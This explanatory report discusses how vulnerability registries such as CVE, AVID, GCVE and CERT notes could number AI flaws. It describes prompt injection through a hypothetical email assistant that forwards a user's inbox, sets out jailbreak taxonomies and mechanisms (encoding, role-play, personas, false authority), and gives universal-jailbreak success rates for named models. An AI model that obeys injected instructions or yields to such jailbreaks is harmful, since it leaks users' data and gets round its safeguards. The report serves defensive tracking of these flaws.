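The CVE program has been trying to give CNAs clearer advice. It formed an AI Working Group in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. In January 2025, the group was writing a document on when AI vulnerabilities should get identifiers, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025).

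By 1 October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the CVE Board's minutes, the draft focused on unsafe loading of model files and on prompt injection, and most problems arise in applications rather than in the models. Board members discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, and supported adding case studies to the CVE website. A final version does not appear to be public as of December 2026, so a CNA that receives a jailbreak report still has to work from the general rules.

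### NVIDIA's argument against numbering models

The chip company NVIDIA goes further than the Working Group's draft. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes that anyone who wants an identifier for a model should ask two questions:

1. Has the model failed at its intended inference function (producing outputs from inputs) in a way that violates a security property?
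2. Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it, or does it only restate an attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA almost always opposes assigning a CVE identifier to a model itself. When someone copies a model by sending it a huge number of queries, NVIDIA blames the application for allowing unlimited queries or returning too much detail. When a model repeats private records from its training data, the company recommends controls in the surrounding system. When a jailbreak succeeds, it blames the application for failing to catch a hostile request. If malicious code runs when a program loads a model, NVIDIA says the program should get the identifier.

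The one exception is deliberate poisoning. NVIDIA accepts that people could track a backdoored weights file as a distinct item, but thinks that checking where models and data come from would often work better.

NVIDIA compares a model to a database. If a website lets visitors insert commands into its database queries, the website gets the CVE identifier, because the database worked as designed. NVIDIA thinks the same reasoning applies to a model. It adds that an identifier for something nobody can patch only creates noise for the people who have to act on the CVE list.

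That last point is persuasive, especially now that the catalogue is growing so fast. The database comparison is weaker. A careful website developer can send a visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models don't separate the two as firmly, and Reddy and Gujral note that checking the format of the input doesn't reliably stop prompt injection. Careful developers can therefore still ship a vulnerable application, partly because of a model another company supplied. But they can at least limit the damage. The programmer Willison (2025) points out that attacks like EchoLeak need a system that combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The application's developers usually control all three, which is a good reason to assign the identifier to the application.

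The answer to NVIDIA's first question also depends on what "intended" covers. If a model's intended function is only to turn inputs into outputs, nothing it writes can be a failure. But if its developer trained it to refuse weapons questions, a jailbreak that gets it to answer them makes it fail at something the developer intended.

The assumption behind the second question, that models share their weaknesses, holds for broad classes of attack. FAR.AI's tests showed that particular jailbreaks vary much more from model to model. A customer choosing between models would want to know about these differences, but a leaderboard may show them better than hundreds of CVE records.

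### The case for numbering model flaws

Zafran argues that without shared identifiers, researchers may describe the same way of poisoning data differently, which makes it harder for defenders to write detection rules or set deadlines for a fix. Zafran sells security products, but the Ollama delay suggests that a missing identifier can slow people down even when a patch exists.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and CWE can't fully describe AI flaws, because these flaws depend on data quality, outside sources and where people use the system. It proposes a separate database for AI vulnerabilities but leaves open how to measure severity in it.

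Cattell and colleagues want a system parallel to CVE, called Common Flaws and Exposures, for flaws in machine-learning models. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. A model that treats one group unfairly could therefore have a flaw without any attacker or security breach.

Proponents of a separate system mainly argue that people expect models to make mistakes. A developer learns almost nothing from one spam message that gets through a filter, and even thousands may only require an update to the training data. But a repeatable way to get any message through is worth reporting. For some failures, a single case is unacceptable, while others need a large, fair sample before anyone can call them a flaw. CVE records have no established way to express this difference.

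The proposal gives a lot of power to whoever writes the intent and scope. A developer could describe its model so narrowly that hardly any failure would count. Cattell and colleagues would limit this by extending the scope to common uses the developer hadn't foreseen and sending disputes to an independent panel. The panel would have to be larger and faster than the one at DEF CON.

### The mail filter that got a number

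The CVE program has assigned an identifier to something close to a model flaw before. Proofpoint Email Protection used machine learning to score emails and included the scores in the message headers. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect enough scores to build a copy of the model, use the copy to learn which emails scored well, and write malicious emails that would too. Cattell and colleagues describe CVE-2019-20634 as the first CVE identifier for a problem that a machine-learning model caused.

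Both sides can cite this record. It shows that a CNA can assign a CVE identifier to an attack on a model's judgement. But the record lists Proofpoint's product, and the remedy was to reveal less information, much as NVIDIA would recommend. Under the current rules, fooling an imperfect filter would probably not qualify for an identifier, though the exposed scores might count as a specific weakness in the product.

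The other fields describe the flaw poorly. The NVD files it under "Incorrect Comparison", from which a reader learns little about copied models. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists a CVSS score of 3.7, or low, on its page *CVE-2019-20634* (2020). Cattell and colleagues doubt that the flaw was a straightforward security problem, because the attacker needs many scored examples. They also point to a similar discovery in Cylance's malware detector, for which CERT published a note but nobody assigned a CVE identifier.

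### How many records concern AI

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues named only two machine-learning CVEs that MITRE recognised: the Proofpoint flaw and one that let attackers run code through a language-model tool. Maugeri searched the CVE list systematically for *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025) and found far more.

Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three classes. In its actor-critic design, one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The counts below are calculated from his percentages.

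| Class | Share of records | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain (ordinary vulnerabilities in software used for AI) | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI (attacks on the AI itself) | 0.52% | 670 |

The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's list of attack types. Some types hardly appeared. Most of the growth in adversarial records occurred from 2024 onwards.

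On the CVE list, ordinary bugs in AI software outnumber attacks on the AI by about two to one, which agrees with the Working Group's view that most problems arise outside the model. But the rules for assigning CVE identifiers partly explain the ratio. If CNAs refuse to assign identifiers to most jailbreaks, few can appear on the list, no matter how many researchers find.

The small classes are also sensitive to classification errors. If the system wrongly marked 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 630 false positives, nearly as many records as the class contains. Maugeri recommends more detailed CVE records and wants later studies to use the full advisories and stronger models.

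### What the 2026 pilot covers

OpenAI and Anthropic have temporary CNA status under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* because AI companies can now find software bugs faster than the program's existing process can handle them. The pilot is not meant for numbering failures of the companies' own models. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum said that the extra bug reports were adding work at every stage, from checking to patching.

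The pilot runs for six months, after which the program will review it. A participating company must have reproducible evidence for each bug, and a person must validate it. If the software's supplier is a CNA, the company must let the supplier assign the identifier. Otherwise, the company must contact the supplier, who can choose another CNA. If nobody else has assigned an identifier within 72 hours, the company may do so itself.

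The pilot's requirements are about software bugs, even if the "frontier labs' products and applications" mentioned in its introduction include the companies' own chatbots. Each record should point to a repository or a download, which a hosted chatbot doesn't have, and no requirement covers jailbreaks or harmful answers.

If Claude finds a memory error in a small open-source library whose maintainers aren't a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), Anthropic may be able to assign the error a CVE identifier three days after telling the maintainers. The pilot doesn't add any requirement for Anthropic to assign an identifier when a user jailbreaks Claude.

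## What a single identifier should cover

Anyone who builds a registry for the failures that fall outside CVE has to decide what each number refers to. The email assistant that sometimes forwards its user's inbox offers five possibilities:

1. the exact message that set off the failure (a prompt)
2. hiding instructions in an email (a technique)
3. the model's tendency to follow instructions in text that the user only wanted summarised (a weakness in the model)
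4. the assistant's ability to send mail without asking the user (a weakness in the product)
5. one occasion on which a stranger obtained a real user's mail (an event)

An event is over before anyone records it. The company that sells the assistant can fix the product's weakness by adding a confirmation button, but the model will still follow hidden instructions in other products. The technique of hiding instructions may work somewhere for as long as people use language models. If a registry gives all of these the same kind of number, nobody can tell from the numbers how many problems exist or how many have been fixed.

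### Records that are too small or too large

Giving every prompt its own identifier would create many near-duplicate records. FAR.AI's 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, for example, would each get a separate record. The developer couldn't tell from these whether it needed to make three repairs or 448, and the next automated search would add hundreds more records.

A record can also cover too much. A number for "language models follow instructions in text they read" would apply to products from every company. No developer could close it, and a customer couldn't use it to check a particular assistant. An entry that broad works better as a category, like CWE-1427 for prompt injection. Groups of jailbreaks need category numbers too.

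CVE avoids both extremes by telling its assigners to give different numbers to vulnerabilities that are independently fixable, meaning that a developer could fix one and leave the other in place. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed this test to replace counting by type of vulnerability. GitHub applied the test in January 2026. It withdrew a number it had reserved two days earlier, because the software's advisory covered more than one vulnerability. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24402 REJECTED* (2026) reproduces the notice, in which GitHub suggested splitting the advisory and requesting a number for each part.

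The test is harder to apply to a model, because its developer can't fix a jailbreak by editing a single line of code. A new filter may block ten techniques at once, and the only way to find out which ones is to try them. A registry could start by provisionally assigning one number to each way of failing, within one model line or product, that one developer could repair. After a fix, the developer would measure again how often each technique worked. If one technique still worked as often as before, while the others under the same number had almost stopped working, it would probably need its own number.

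### AVID's two kinds of number

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) assigns a vulnerability number to a recurring failure and a report number to each documented occurrence. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines vulnerabilities to include unintended failures, such as demographic bias, so they don't need an attacker and are closer to what other sections call flaws.

AVID-2022-V001, for example, is about gender bias in bert-base-uncased, an early language model from Google. AVID links it to two reports. AVID-2022-R0001 measured the bias with the HONEST metric, and AVID-2022-R0003 used the Winobias dataset to look for stereotypes about professions. Someone who runs a different test on the same model can add a third report without creating a second vulnerability.

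In this example, AVID's own documentation wrongly names AVID-2022-R0002 as the second report. That report concerns xlm-roberta-base, another model with its own vulnerability number. The OECD's catalogue page about AVID, *AI Vulnerability Database*, repeats the mistake. Readers can catch it because each number still leads to one record.

Reports come in four types, which AVID's *Base Classes* ranks by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

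- An issue rests on a single sample or a handful.
- An advisory is a qualitative judgement based on several incidents. (The word has nothing to do with the public notice that accompanies a patch.)
- A measurement has data and a metric.
- A detection is a measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test.

The email researcher's first leaked message would be an issue, and her 12 failures in 200 attempts would be a measurement. If she had beforehand set a limit of 3%, she could call the measurement a detection, because the whole Wilson interval lies above 3%.

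AVID's maintainers rebuilt the database in 2026. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that it now covers only general-purpose AI, including the tools and applications around the models. New importers create AVID reports from NVD entries, case studies in MITRE's ATLAS collection of attacks on AI, and results from two testing programs, garak and Inspect AI. Another importer uses an AI agent to write a report from a web address. The first release after the rebuild added 277 reports.

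AVID's maintainers also stopped issuing vulnerability numbers, because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The documentation for Modsys, a testing tool that can submit results to AVID, describes the older process. An editor checked each report, then either created a new vulnerability entry from it or merged it with an existing one, a step that is now on hold.

On 23 March 2026, AVID's *Database* listed 740 reports and 39 vulnerabilities. The newest reports were less than a week old, but no vulnerability had an identifier dated after 2023. Of the 707 reports with 2026 identifiers, 511 were single garak tests of six models, 93 repeated CVE records, and most of the other 103 described jailbreaks.

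Because a program filed the garak reports separately for each model and test, a single idea can take up many records. Fifteen of the tests disguise text in different encodings, which makes 90 records across the six models. The reports' titles give the model and the test but not whether the model failed, so the total of 511 isn't a count of failures. Customers can still use the records to compare six models on the same test, but without new vulnerability numbers, there is nothing to group the 90 encoding records under.

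AVID also assigns numbers to a mix of the five possible units. Report AVID-2026-R0010 covers a bug in a product called DB-GPT, and AVID-2026-R0062 covers a technique that works on several models; neither is a single occurrence. Among the older vulnerabilities, AVID-2022-V005 is an event, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car. AVID-2023-V026, about ChatGPT inventing references to scientific papers, is too broad to close because it doesn't specify a version of ChatGPT or an acceptable error rate.

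AVID's decision to pause its vulnerability numbers was an honest response to a real disagreement, but it left the database without a current number for the flaw a developer would repair.

### What to record about the affected system

A report number is useful only if readers know what the report's author tested. The table lists the fields that make up the affected configuration, filled in as the email researcher might complete them.

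| Field | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Provider | The mail company, using another developer's model |
| Model family | As named in the assistant's help pages |
| Dated version | Not shown to users |
| Access route | Web application, paid account |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Hidden |
| Sampling settings | Users can't see or change them |
| Tools | Can read the inbox and send mail without confirmation |
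| Safeguards | Unknown; no warning appeared |
| Test date | 3 to 5 August 2026, with times in UTC |

A record should never have a blank field, because a blank, like the dash in the EchoLeak record, could mean "hidden", "none" or "not recorded".

Some AVID entries name a dated version, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, which a reader can match to a particular release. Others name only gpt-5-nano or ChatGPT.

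When a hosted model has no visible version, the date, time and session identifier are the best substitutes, because the provider can use them to look up which version was running and add it to the record later. The registry also needs a format that can list a service as the affected item. Records in GCVE, the decentralised numbering system discussed below, can describe a hosted service, a programming interface or one customer's configuration instead of a shipped version (Dulaunoy, *GCVE*, 2026).

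The researcher can also detect some changes from outside by repeating her test. Suppose she makes another 200 attempts a month later and sees no failures. If the true rate were still 6%, the chance of that would be

$$0.94^{200} \approx 0.000004$$

Even at 3.5%, the low end of her interval, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. If her attempts are independent and her own set-up is the same, something on the company's side has almost certainly changed. She can't tell whether it was the model, the hidden instructions or a filter, so she should record two dated results and list the version as unknown. Even if the rate had stayed the same, the company could have changed the model in ways her test doesn't detect.

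Models that people download are easier to identify. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file at all. If a report gives the hash of the weights file, anyone can check whether their copy is identical.

The same model can have more than one hash, though. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, DS-20202's repository *auto-debias-gender-bert-base-uncased* offers a variant of the BERT model from AVID's example. A bot added a second copy of the weights in another file format. The two files hold the same model but have different hashes, so a report that listed only one hash would seem not to apply to people who had downloaded the other file. The report should list a hash for every known format, along with the repository's commit number, which identifies one saved state of all the files.

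People also compress models and train them further, which changes the hash and the behaviour. Someone has to test a modified copy before the registry lists it as affected. The title of DS-20202's variant suggests an attempt to remove the bias that AVID-2022-V001 describes, so the old record may not apply to it.

### Keeping numbers permanent

People will cite an identifier in contracts, scanners and court filings that the registry's staff never see. Correcting the registry's record won't correct those citations, so the identifier's meaning must never change.

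The safest identifiers contain no information that could turn out to be wrong. An identifier containing "xAI" would have gone out of date when the company became SpaceXAI. Severity, model names and failure types can change too. Even a year can mislead, since AVID-2026-R0001 refers to a vulnerability reported in 2024. A year does little harm if everyone understands that it is only the year the identifier was issued.

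Nobody should reuse a number, even one assigned by mistake. Gaps are fine if the registry explains them. AVID's list has no AVID-2026-R0201 or AVID-2026-R0252, and no note about either, so a reader who finds one of them in an old document can't tell whether it is a typing error or a withdrawn report. CVE handles this better, because the number that GitHub withdrew in January still has an entry with the reason for the withdrawal.

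Most changes to a record put it in one of a few states. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v3.0*, since superseded, had procedures for disputes, rejections and mergers. A registry for AI failures could use the following set.

| State | When it applies | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | During an embargo | The number and who holds it |
| Published | After the embargo | The full record, with a dated list of changes |
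| Disputed | Someone credible denies that the flaw exists or is a flaw | The full record and both positions |
| Merged | Two numbers turn out to cover one flaw | A link from the newer number to the older one |
| Split | One number turns out to cover several flaws | Links from the old number to all the new ones |
| Withdrawn | The record was a mistake | The number, the reason and a link to any replacement |

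Reserving a number early lets everyone involved use the same identifier in private. The vulnerability database VulDB, according to its *CVE Numbering Authority*, tells the submitter the number as soon as it reserves one and expects people to use it from then on.

When a record is split, none of the parts should keep the old number, because earlier citations could refer to any of them. A disputed record should stay visible, since a developer could otherwise hide an embarrassing flaw by denying it.

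Withdrawals after publication can be rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 1,648 rejected CVE numbers labelled 2025. CNAs rejected 1,545 before publication, often after noticing a duplicate or deciding that the bug wasn't a vulnerability. They rejected 85 after publication and 18 after a dispute. Another 120 were under dispute then. AI records may need more corrections because it is harder to tell whether two AI failures have the same cause.

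### Who should assign the numbers

If one organisation assigns every number, its staff can compare each new report with all the old ones, but they can also fall behind, as NIST's analysts did with the NVD. CVE divides the work among numbering authorities (CNAs), which each have an agreed scope and all draw on one series of numbers. VulDB, for example, first contacts the CNA that covers the product and takes over only if that CNA rejects or disputes the report.

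This system depends on the assigners communicating. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* lists common causes of wrong numbers, including two CNAs assigning separate numbers to the same vulnerability without talking to each other, typing errors, and poor research into which products share code.

GCVE goes further and drops the agreed scopes. GCVE's *Global CVE Allocation System Announced* (2025) introduced it in April 2025, after what CyberScoop's *GCVE launches as a decentralized system for tracking software vulnerabilities* calls repeated funding crises at CVE. CIRCL in Luxembourg runs it. Each assigner gets a number of its own, which becomes part of every identifier it issues:

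$$\text{GCVE-[assigner]-[year]-[serial number]}$$

Each GCVE identifier includes its assigner's number, so two assigners can't issue the same identifier by accident and don't have to coordinate. CVE's number is 0, so EchoLeak is GCVE-0-2025-32711. An assigner may also keep its existing labels. VulDB's *Global CVE Allocation System* gives the example of VDB-305076, which becomes GCVE-100-305076. AVID could also join without renumbering its entries.

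The drawback is that one vulnerability can have many numbers. GCVE's *Recommendations and Best Practices for ID Allocation* (2026) presents this as a strength, because assigners can record different views when suppliers disagree about a vulnerability. It recommends cross-references between related numbers but doesn't require them. Assigners must publish how they work, and readers choose which assigners to trust.

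Dulaunoy, who represents GCVE, concedes that independent assigners may publish poor or malicious records. He also says more work is needed to help users answer simple questions, such as which claim is authoritative for their product. A hospital's IT department may lack the time or expertise to choose among assigners.

An AI registry could let almost anyone issue numbers for reports, as in GCVE, because two people may each record what they observed without contradicting each other. Only assigners with an agreed scope would issue numbers for flaws, as in CVE. A developer could number flaws in its own models, but it has a reason to undercount them, so researchers would need an outside assigner if the developer refused to number a flaw.

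### One failure in two model versions and a product

Suppose the email researcher wants to know how much of the problem comes from the model. She writes a small test program that gives the model only her message and a simulated mail tool. The model's March version fails in 30 of 200 attempts, and its June version fails in 10 of 200. The mail company confirms that its assistant, which failed in 12 of 200, uses the June version.

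| Configuration | Failures in 200 attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| March version, test program | 30 (15%) | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| June version, test program | 10 (5%) | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| June version, email assistant | 12 (6%) | 3.5% to 10.2% |

She has tested three configurations, so she files three reports. Under the provisional rule, they describe two flaws.

The model's flaw gets one number that covers both versions. The intervals suggest that the June version is better, but it fails in the same way, and the same developer is responsible for fixing it. If each version got its own number, a developer that released a version every month would have twelve numbers a year for the same problem, and customers couldn't easily follow the problem from one version to the next. The record should list both versions with their failure rates.

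The email assistant gets its own identifier because the mail company can fix its part without the model's developer, by requiring users to approve outgoing mail. That would protect the assistant's users even if the model never improved, but not users of other products built on the model. If the developer instead trained the model to ignore this particular message, the assistant would still send mail without approval, and a different message might work. The two records could therefore close years apart.

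One argument for a single identifier comes from version 4.0 of CVE's rules. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes the requirement that products which are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one identifier. The assistant shares the model, but it can also send mail unsupervised, a weakness the model lacks. NVIDIA would assign an identifier only to that weakness, which is also the more likely of the two to get a CVE identifier.

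The shared-code rule would apply to a simpler product. Suppose another company sells a tool that only displays the model's summaries, and hidden text in an email can make those summaries false. If the company can't do anything about this except wait for a better model, the tool doesn't need its own flaw number, and the registry should list it as an affected product in the model's record.

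## Defining and numbering classes of jailbreak

If each developer's flaw gets its own number, a jailbreak that works on five companies' models will have five numbers, and none of them will show that the flaws share a cause. A registry can show this by also numbering the jailbreak class, the group of jailbreaks that share a mechanism, and citing that number in all five records. Like a CWE entry, the class record would never be closed, even after all five companies fix their models.

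The class needs a record because a prompt is easy to reword. For the FAR.AI tests reported in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) mostly adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them. Developers patch prompts that circulate widely, so the team expected exact copies to work less well. They kept the mechanism and wrote a new prompt around it. Attackers can do the same, so a list of exact prompts would soon be out of date.

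### Three places to draw the boundary

Suppose a registry receives two jailbreaks. One disguises a forbidden request by encoding it, and the other by framing it as role-play. If the registry sorts jailbreaks by how the prompt is built, these belong to two classes. If it sorts them by which safeguard failed, they may belong to one class, because both got past the filter that checks users' requests. If it sorts them by which defence would stop them, they may also belong to one class, because a filter that checks the model's answers might stop both.

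Sorting jailbreaks by the safeguard they target would help developers, who have to know what to repair. But outsiders usually can't see the safeguards, and even experts with a full description of an attack disagree about which one it targets. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, two coders independently classified the same attacks. They agreed on the attack class 79% of the time but on the targeted safeguard only 41%.

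Sorting jailbreaks by defence is unreliable because defences change. If the developer updates its input filter to decode text, the two jailbreaks no longer have the same defences, although neither prompt has changed. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put 17 jailbreak attacks into a taxonomy and also tested them against eight defences. A registry should also keep classification separate from testing. It can number classes by how the prompt is built, then record which safeguards failed and which defences worked as dated test results.

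### MLCommons' taxonomy

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, classifies jailbreaks by how they are constructed. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues published its taxonomy in February 2026, as version 0.7 of the consortium's jailbreak work, in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. The taxonomy has four families, divided into eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms called leaves.

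The MLCommons team objected to catalogues that group attacks by the harm they cause. An encoding trick and a role-play can both lead to "policy evasion", and a developer who sees only that label can't tell which kind of attack succeeded. MLCommons therefore classifies harms separately from attack mechanisms. The same mechanism can be used for many harmful requests, and vice versa.

Each prompt goes into exactly one leaf, and each branch of the taxonomy divides by a single criterion. MLCommons can add a leaf for a new mechanism without moving old prompts. This stability matters for a registry too, because a rise in a class's count should reflect more reports rather than reclassification of old ones.

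These strict rules limit the taxonomy to one message in one conversation, which leaves out attacks over several turns, attacks in other languages, and prompt injection through documents or tools. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) includes attacks over several turns and data poisoning, and counts 50 strategies in seven families. Because the scopes differ, the difference between 17 and 50 is not evidence of how many kinds of jailbreak exist. MITRE's ATLAS collection has long used a single technique number, AML.T0054, for jailbreaking language models. That number is enough to label an attack in an incident report but too broad to guide a repair.

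In October, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied the taxonomy in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate (35.7%), followed by wrappers and schemas (32.8%), which put the request inside a structured format. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording all had rates between 12% and 15%.

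These figures describe categories less well than they seem to. They cover only eleven attacks, so each category's rate depends on one or a few attacks. The automatic judge also made many mistakes. On a human-labelled sample, it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of answers in every category, even for attacks that never worked. All the reported rates are lower, so the benchmark's answers must have been easier to judge than the sample. Nobody can correct the rates without knowing how much easier, and even the ranking is rough because errors may also vary between attacks.

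A low rate is also a poor reason to retire a class. Maple and colleagues point out that some models may resist encoded requests only because they can't decode them. A more capable model could decode and answer them, unless its developer has trained it to refuse them.

### FAR.AI's 67 building blocks

In FAR.AI's catalogue, Timm and colleagues observe that most jailbreaks combine several techniques. They list 67 techniques, sorted by what each does in the finished attack.

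| Role | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can work alone |
| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the attack, for example with a persona or false authority |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content, for example by encoding it |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed further message after the model's first answer |

All 67 are static, meaning they don't adjust to the model's replies while searching for a prompt that works. The team left out adaptive methods, which can be the most effective against well-defended models, because they cost too much to run at this scale.

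The leaderboard test of four flagship models, described earlier, used 360 harmful requests, which the team calls attacker goals. The requests were split equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specific technical content without stating a purpose, and the other half were openly harmful.

A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500. Running all of them on every goal would have been too expensive, so the team tested them in three rounds. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight goals in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The team then ran the remaining combinations on all 72 goals in the domain and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

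| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 designed by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The tester succeeded far more often by reusing a small set of effective techniques. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, random and designed attacks also did best in largely the same pairings (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the tester had exploited the same weak points more efficiently, not discovered new kinds. This supports numbering the techniques instead of the successful combinations.

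The counts of universal jailbreaks may be too low, because FAR.AI's automatic judge missed 23.6% of real successes in a sample checked by people. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every goal would score about 76% and barely qualify as universal. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, the same jailbreak would score 67% and not qualify. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because ten biology jailbreaks qualified on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the tester's failure to find any on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of good biology safeguards than it looks. Timm and colleagues found no sign that judging errors explain the gap between models.

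### What combination does to the numbers

No registry could keep up if every combination had its own number. The 21 augmentations alone can be combined in $2^{21}$ ways, or about 2.1 million, since each is either used or not. FAR.AI counts more than 100 million possible attacks, even after excluding invalid combinations and allowing only one transformation at a time. Numbering only pairs of techniques would still require up to 2,211 records.

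MLCommons files each attack under its dominant mechanism. This keeps the statistics tidy but hides any other techniques the attack uses, so a developer who searches for encoding attacks would miss a role-play attack that also uses encoding. Version 0.7 leaves out prompts in which no mechanism clearly dominates. Such selection is possible in a benchmark but not in a registry, because a registry has to accept what people report.

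It would be better to number only the techniques and let each report list every technique that helps the jailbreak succeed, starting with the one that carries the request. Suppose a jailbreak combines a role-play with an encoding and works in 80 of 200 attempts. It works in 78 of 200 without the encoding, but in only 4 of 200 without the role-play. The encoding adds almost nothing, so the report should list only the role-play. If removing either technique had cut the successes to 4, the report should list both.

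FAR.AI made a similar comparison across its random attacks. For each technique, it subtracted the success rate of combinations without the technique from that of combinations with it. Some techniques made no difference, and a few made the attacks less successful. These are averages, though, so a technique that helps only when combined with one specific other technique could look useless. Removing techniques one at a time from the reported jailbreak is a better test for a single record.

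### One number for many systems

0DIN already gives one identifier to a technique that works on several companies' models. The record *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Essay Title" Tactic* lists each affected model with its score on a standard test and the temperature setting. On the same drug-synthesis test, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 45 and a Mistral model scored 86. A customer therefore needs the result for the specific model as well as the tactic's overall JEF score.

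These identifiers are long random strings, so they don't show how tactics are related. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Fortune Cookie Simulator" Tactic* describes a combination of techniques but has a single identifier. If another jailbreak replaced the fortune cookies with horoscopes, someone would have to decide whether it was new. With class numbers, the two records could share a number for their common mechanism and keep separate identifiers.

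CERT/CC has tried numbering at several levels. In March 2020 it published VU#425163, a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. An attacker who can influence the inputs to such a classifier can make it misclassify them. For example, specially made glasses can fool face recognition, and stickers on a closed test road made a Tesla change lanes.

CERT/CC didn't notify any companies about this note, so none responded. It explained that the note was generic and didn't describe a particular case. It knew of no specific practical solution and recommended general measures, such as training models on examples of the attack. The severity score is 0 with every component left blank, which readers could mistake for a finding that the problem is harmless. People can use the note to cite a shared weakness, but it doesn't identify anything for a particular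 company to fix.

CERT Coordination Center's April 2025 note on chatbots, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), is more useful. It covers two techniques and adds .1 and .2 to the number to distinguish them. The first, nicknamed Inception, worked on eight services, and the second worked on seven of those. Almost the same wording worked on all of them, which is good evidence of a shared weakness.

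CERT/CC's summary mentions statements from several suppliers, but its list of suppliers includes a statement only from DeepSeek. The list gives the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "Unknown". Four of those six had been notified 50 days before publication, Meta 38 days before and X only 17. Microsoft isn't in the list, although both techniques affected its Copilot service.

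DeepSeek replied that this was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It added that the model had made up the supposed internal settings in the example, so nothing had leaked. The list marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first technique, although the description above it names DeepSeek among the affected services. The company seems to have disputed what kind of problem it was, not whether the jailbreak worked. A registry needs one field for whether a jailbreak works and another for what kind of problem it is.

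Three months earlier, the CERT Coordination Center had numbered a jailbreak called Time Bandit as a problem in one product, in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). If the same technique had later worked on a competitor's chatbot, that number would have been too narrow. With a class number for the technique and a flaw number for each developer, a registry would not have to guess how far a jailbreak will spread.

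### A test for admitting a new class

Anyone who proposes a class should first state its mechanism in a sentence or two. For the encoding jailbreaks, the statement might be "The prompt contains the forbidden request in a coded form that the model must decode." It doesn't name a topic, such as weapons or drugs, because the same mechanism can be used for any request.

The proposal should then give examples of requests that fall inside and outside the class. A request written in Base64, a standard way of representing data as text, belongs to the class. A request with a few misspelled words doesn't, because anyone can read it without decoding it. Requests that replace some letters with digits are harder to place, so the definition should explicitly include or exclude them.

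The registry may have to keep its examples private. MLCommons withholds its exact prompts and templates but lets authorised reviewers see them. Replacing the harmful request with a harmless one doesn't make a template safe to publish, since an attacker can put the harmful request back. The public record can describe the boundary of the class, and outside reviewers can check that description against the private examples.

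Next, two people who didn't write the definition should apply it independently. Suppose they sort 100 reported prompts.

| | Coder B: belongs | Coder B: doesn't belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: belongs | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: doesn't belong | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 prompts, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If A said "belongs" 30% of the time and B 25% of the time, without looking at the prompts, they would still agree on about

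$$0.30 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.75 = 0.60$$

of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} \approx 0.63$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the Landis and Koch scale, which *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) uses for its own labels, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement. But with only 100 prompts, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.80, so the true agreement could be moderate.

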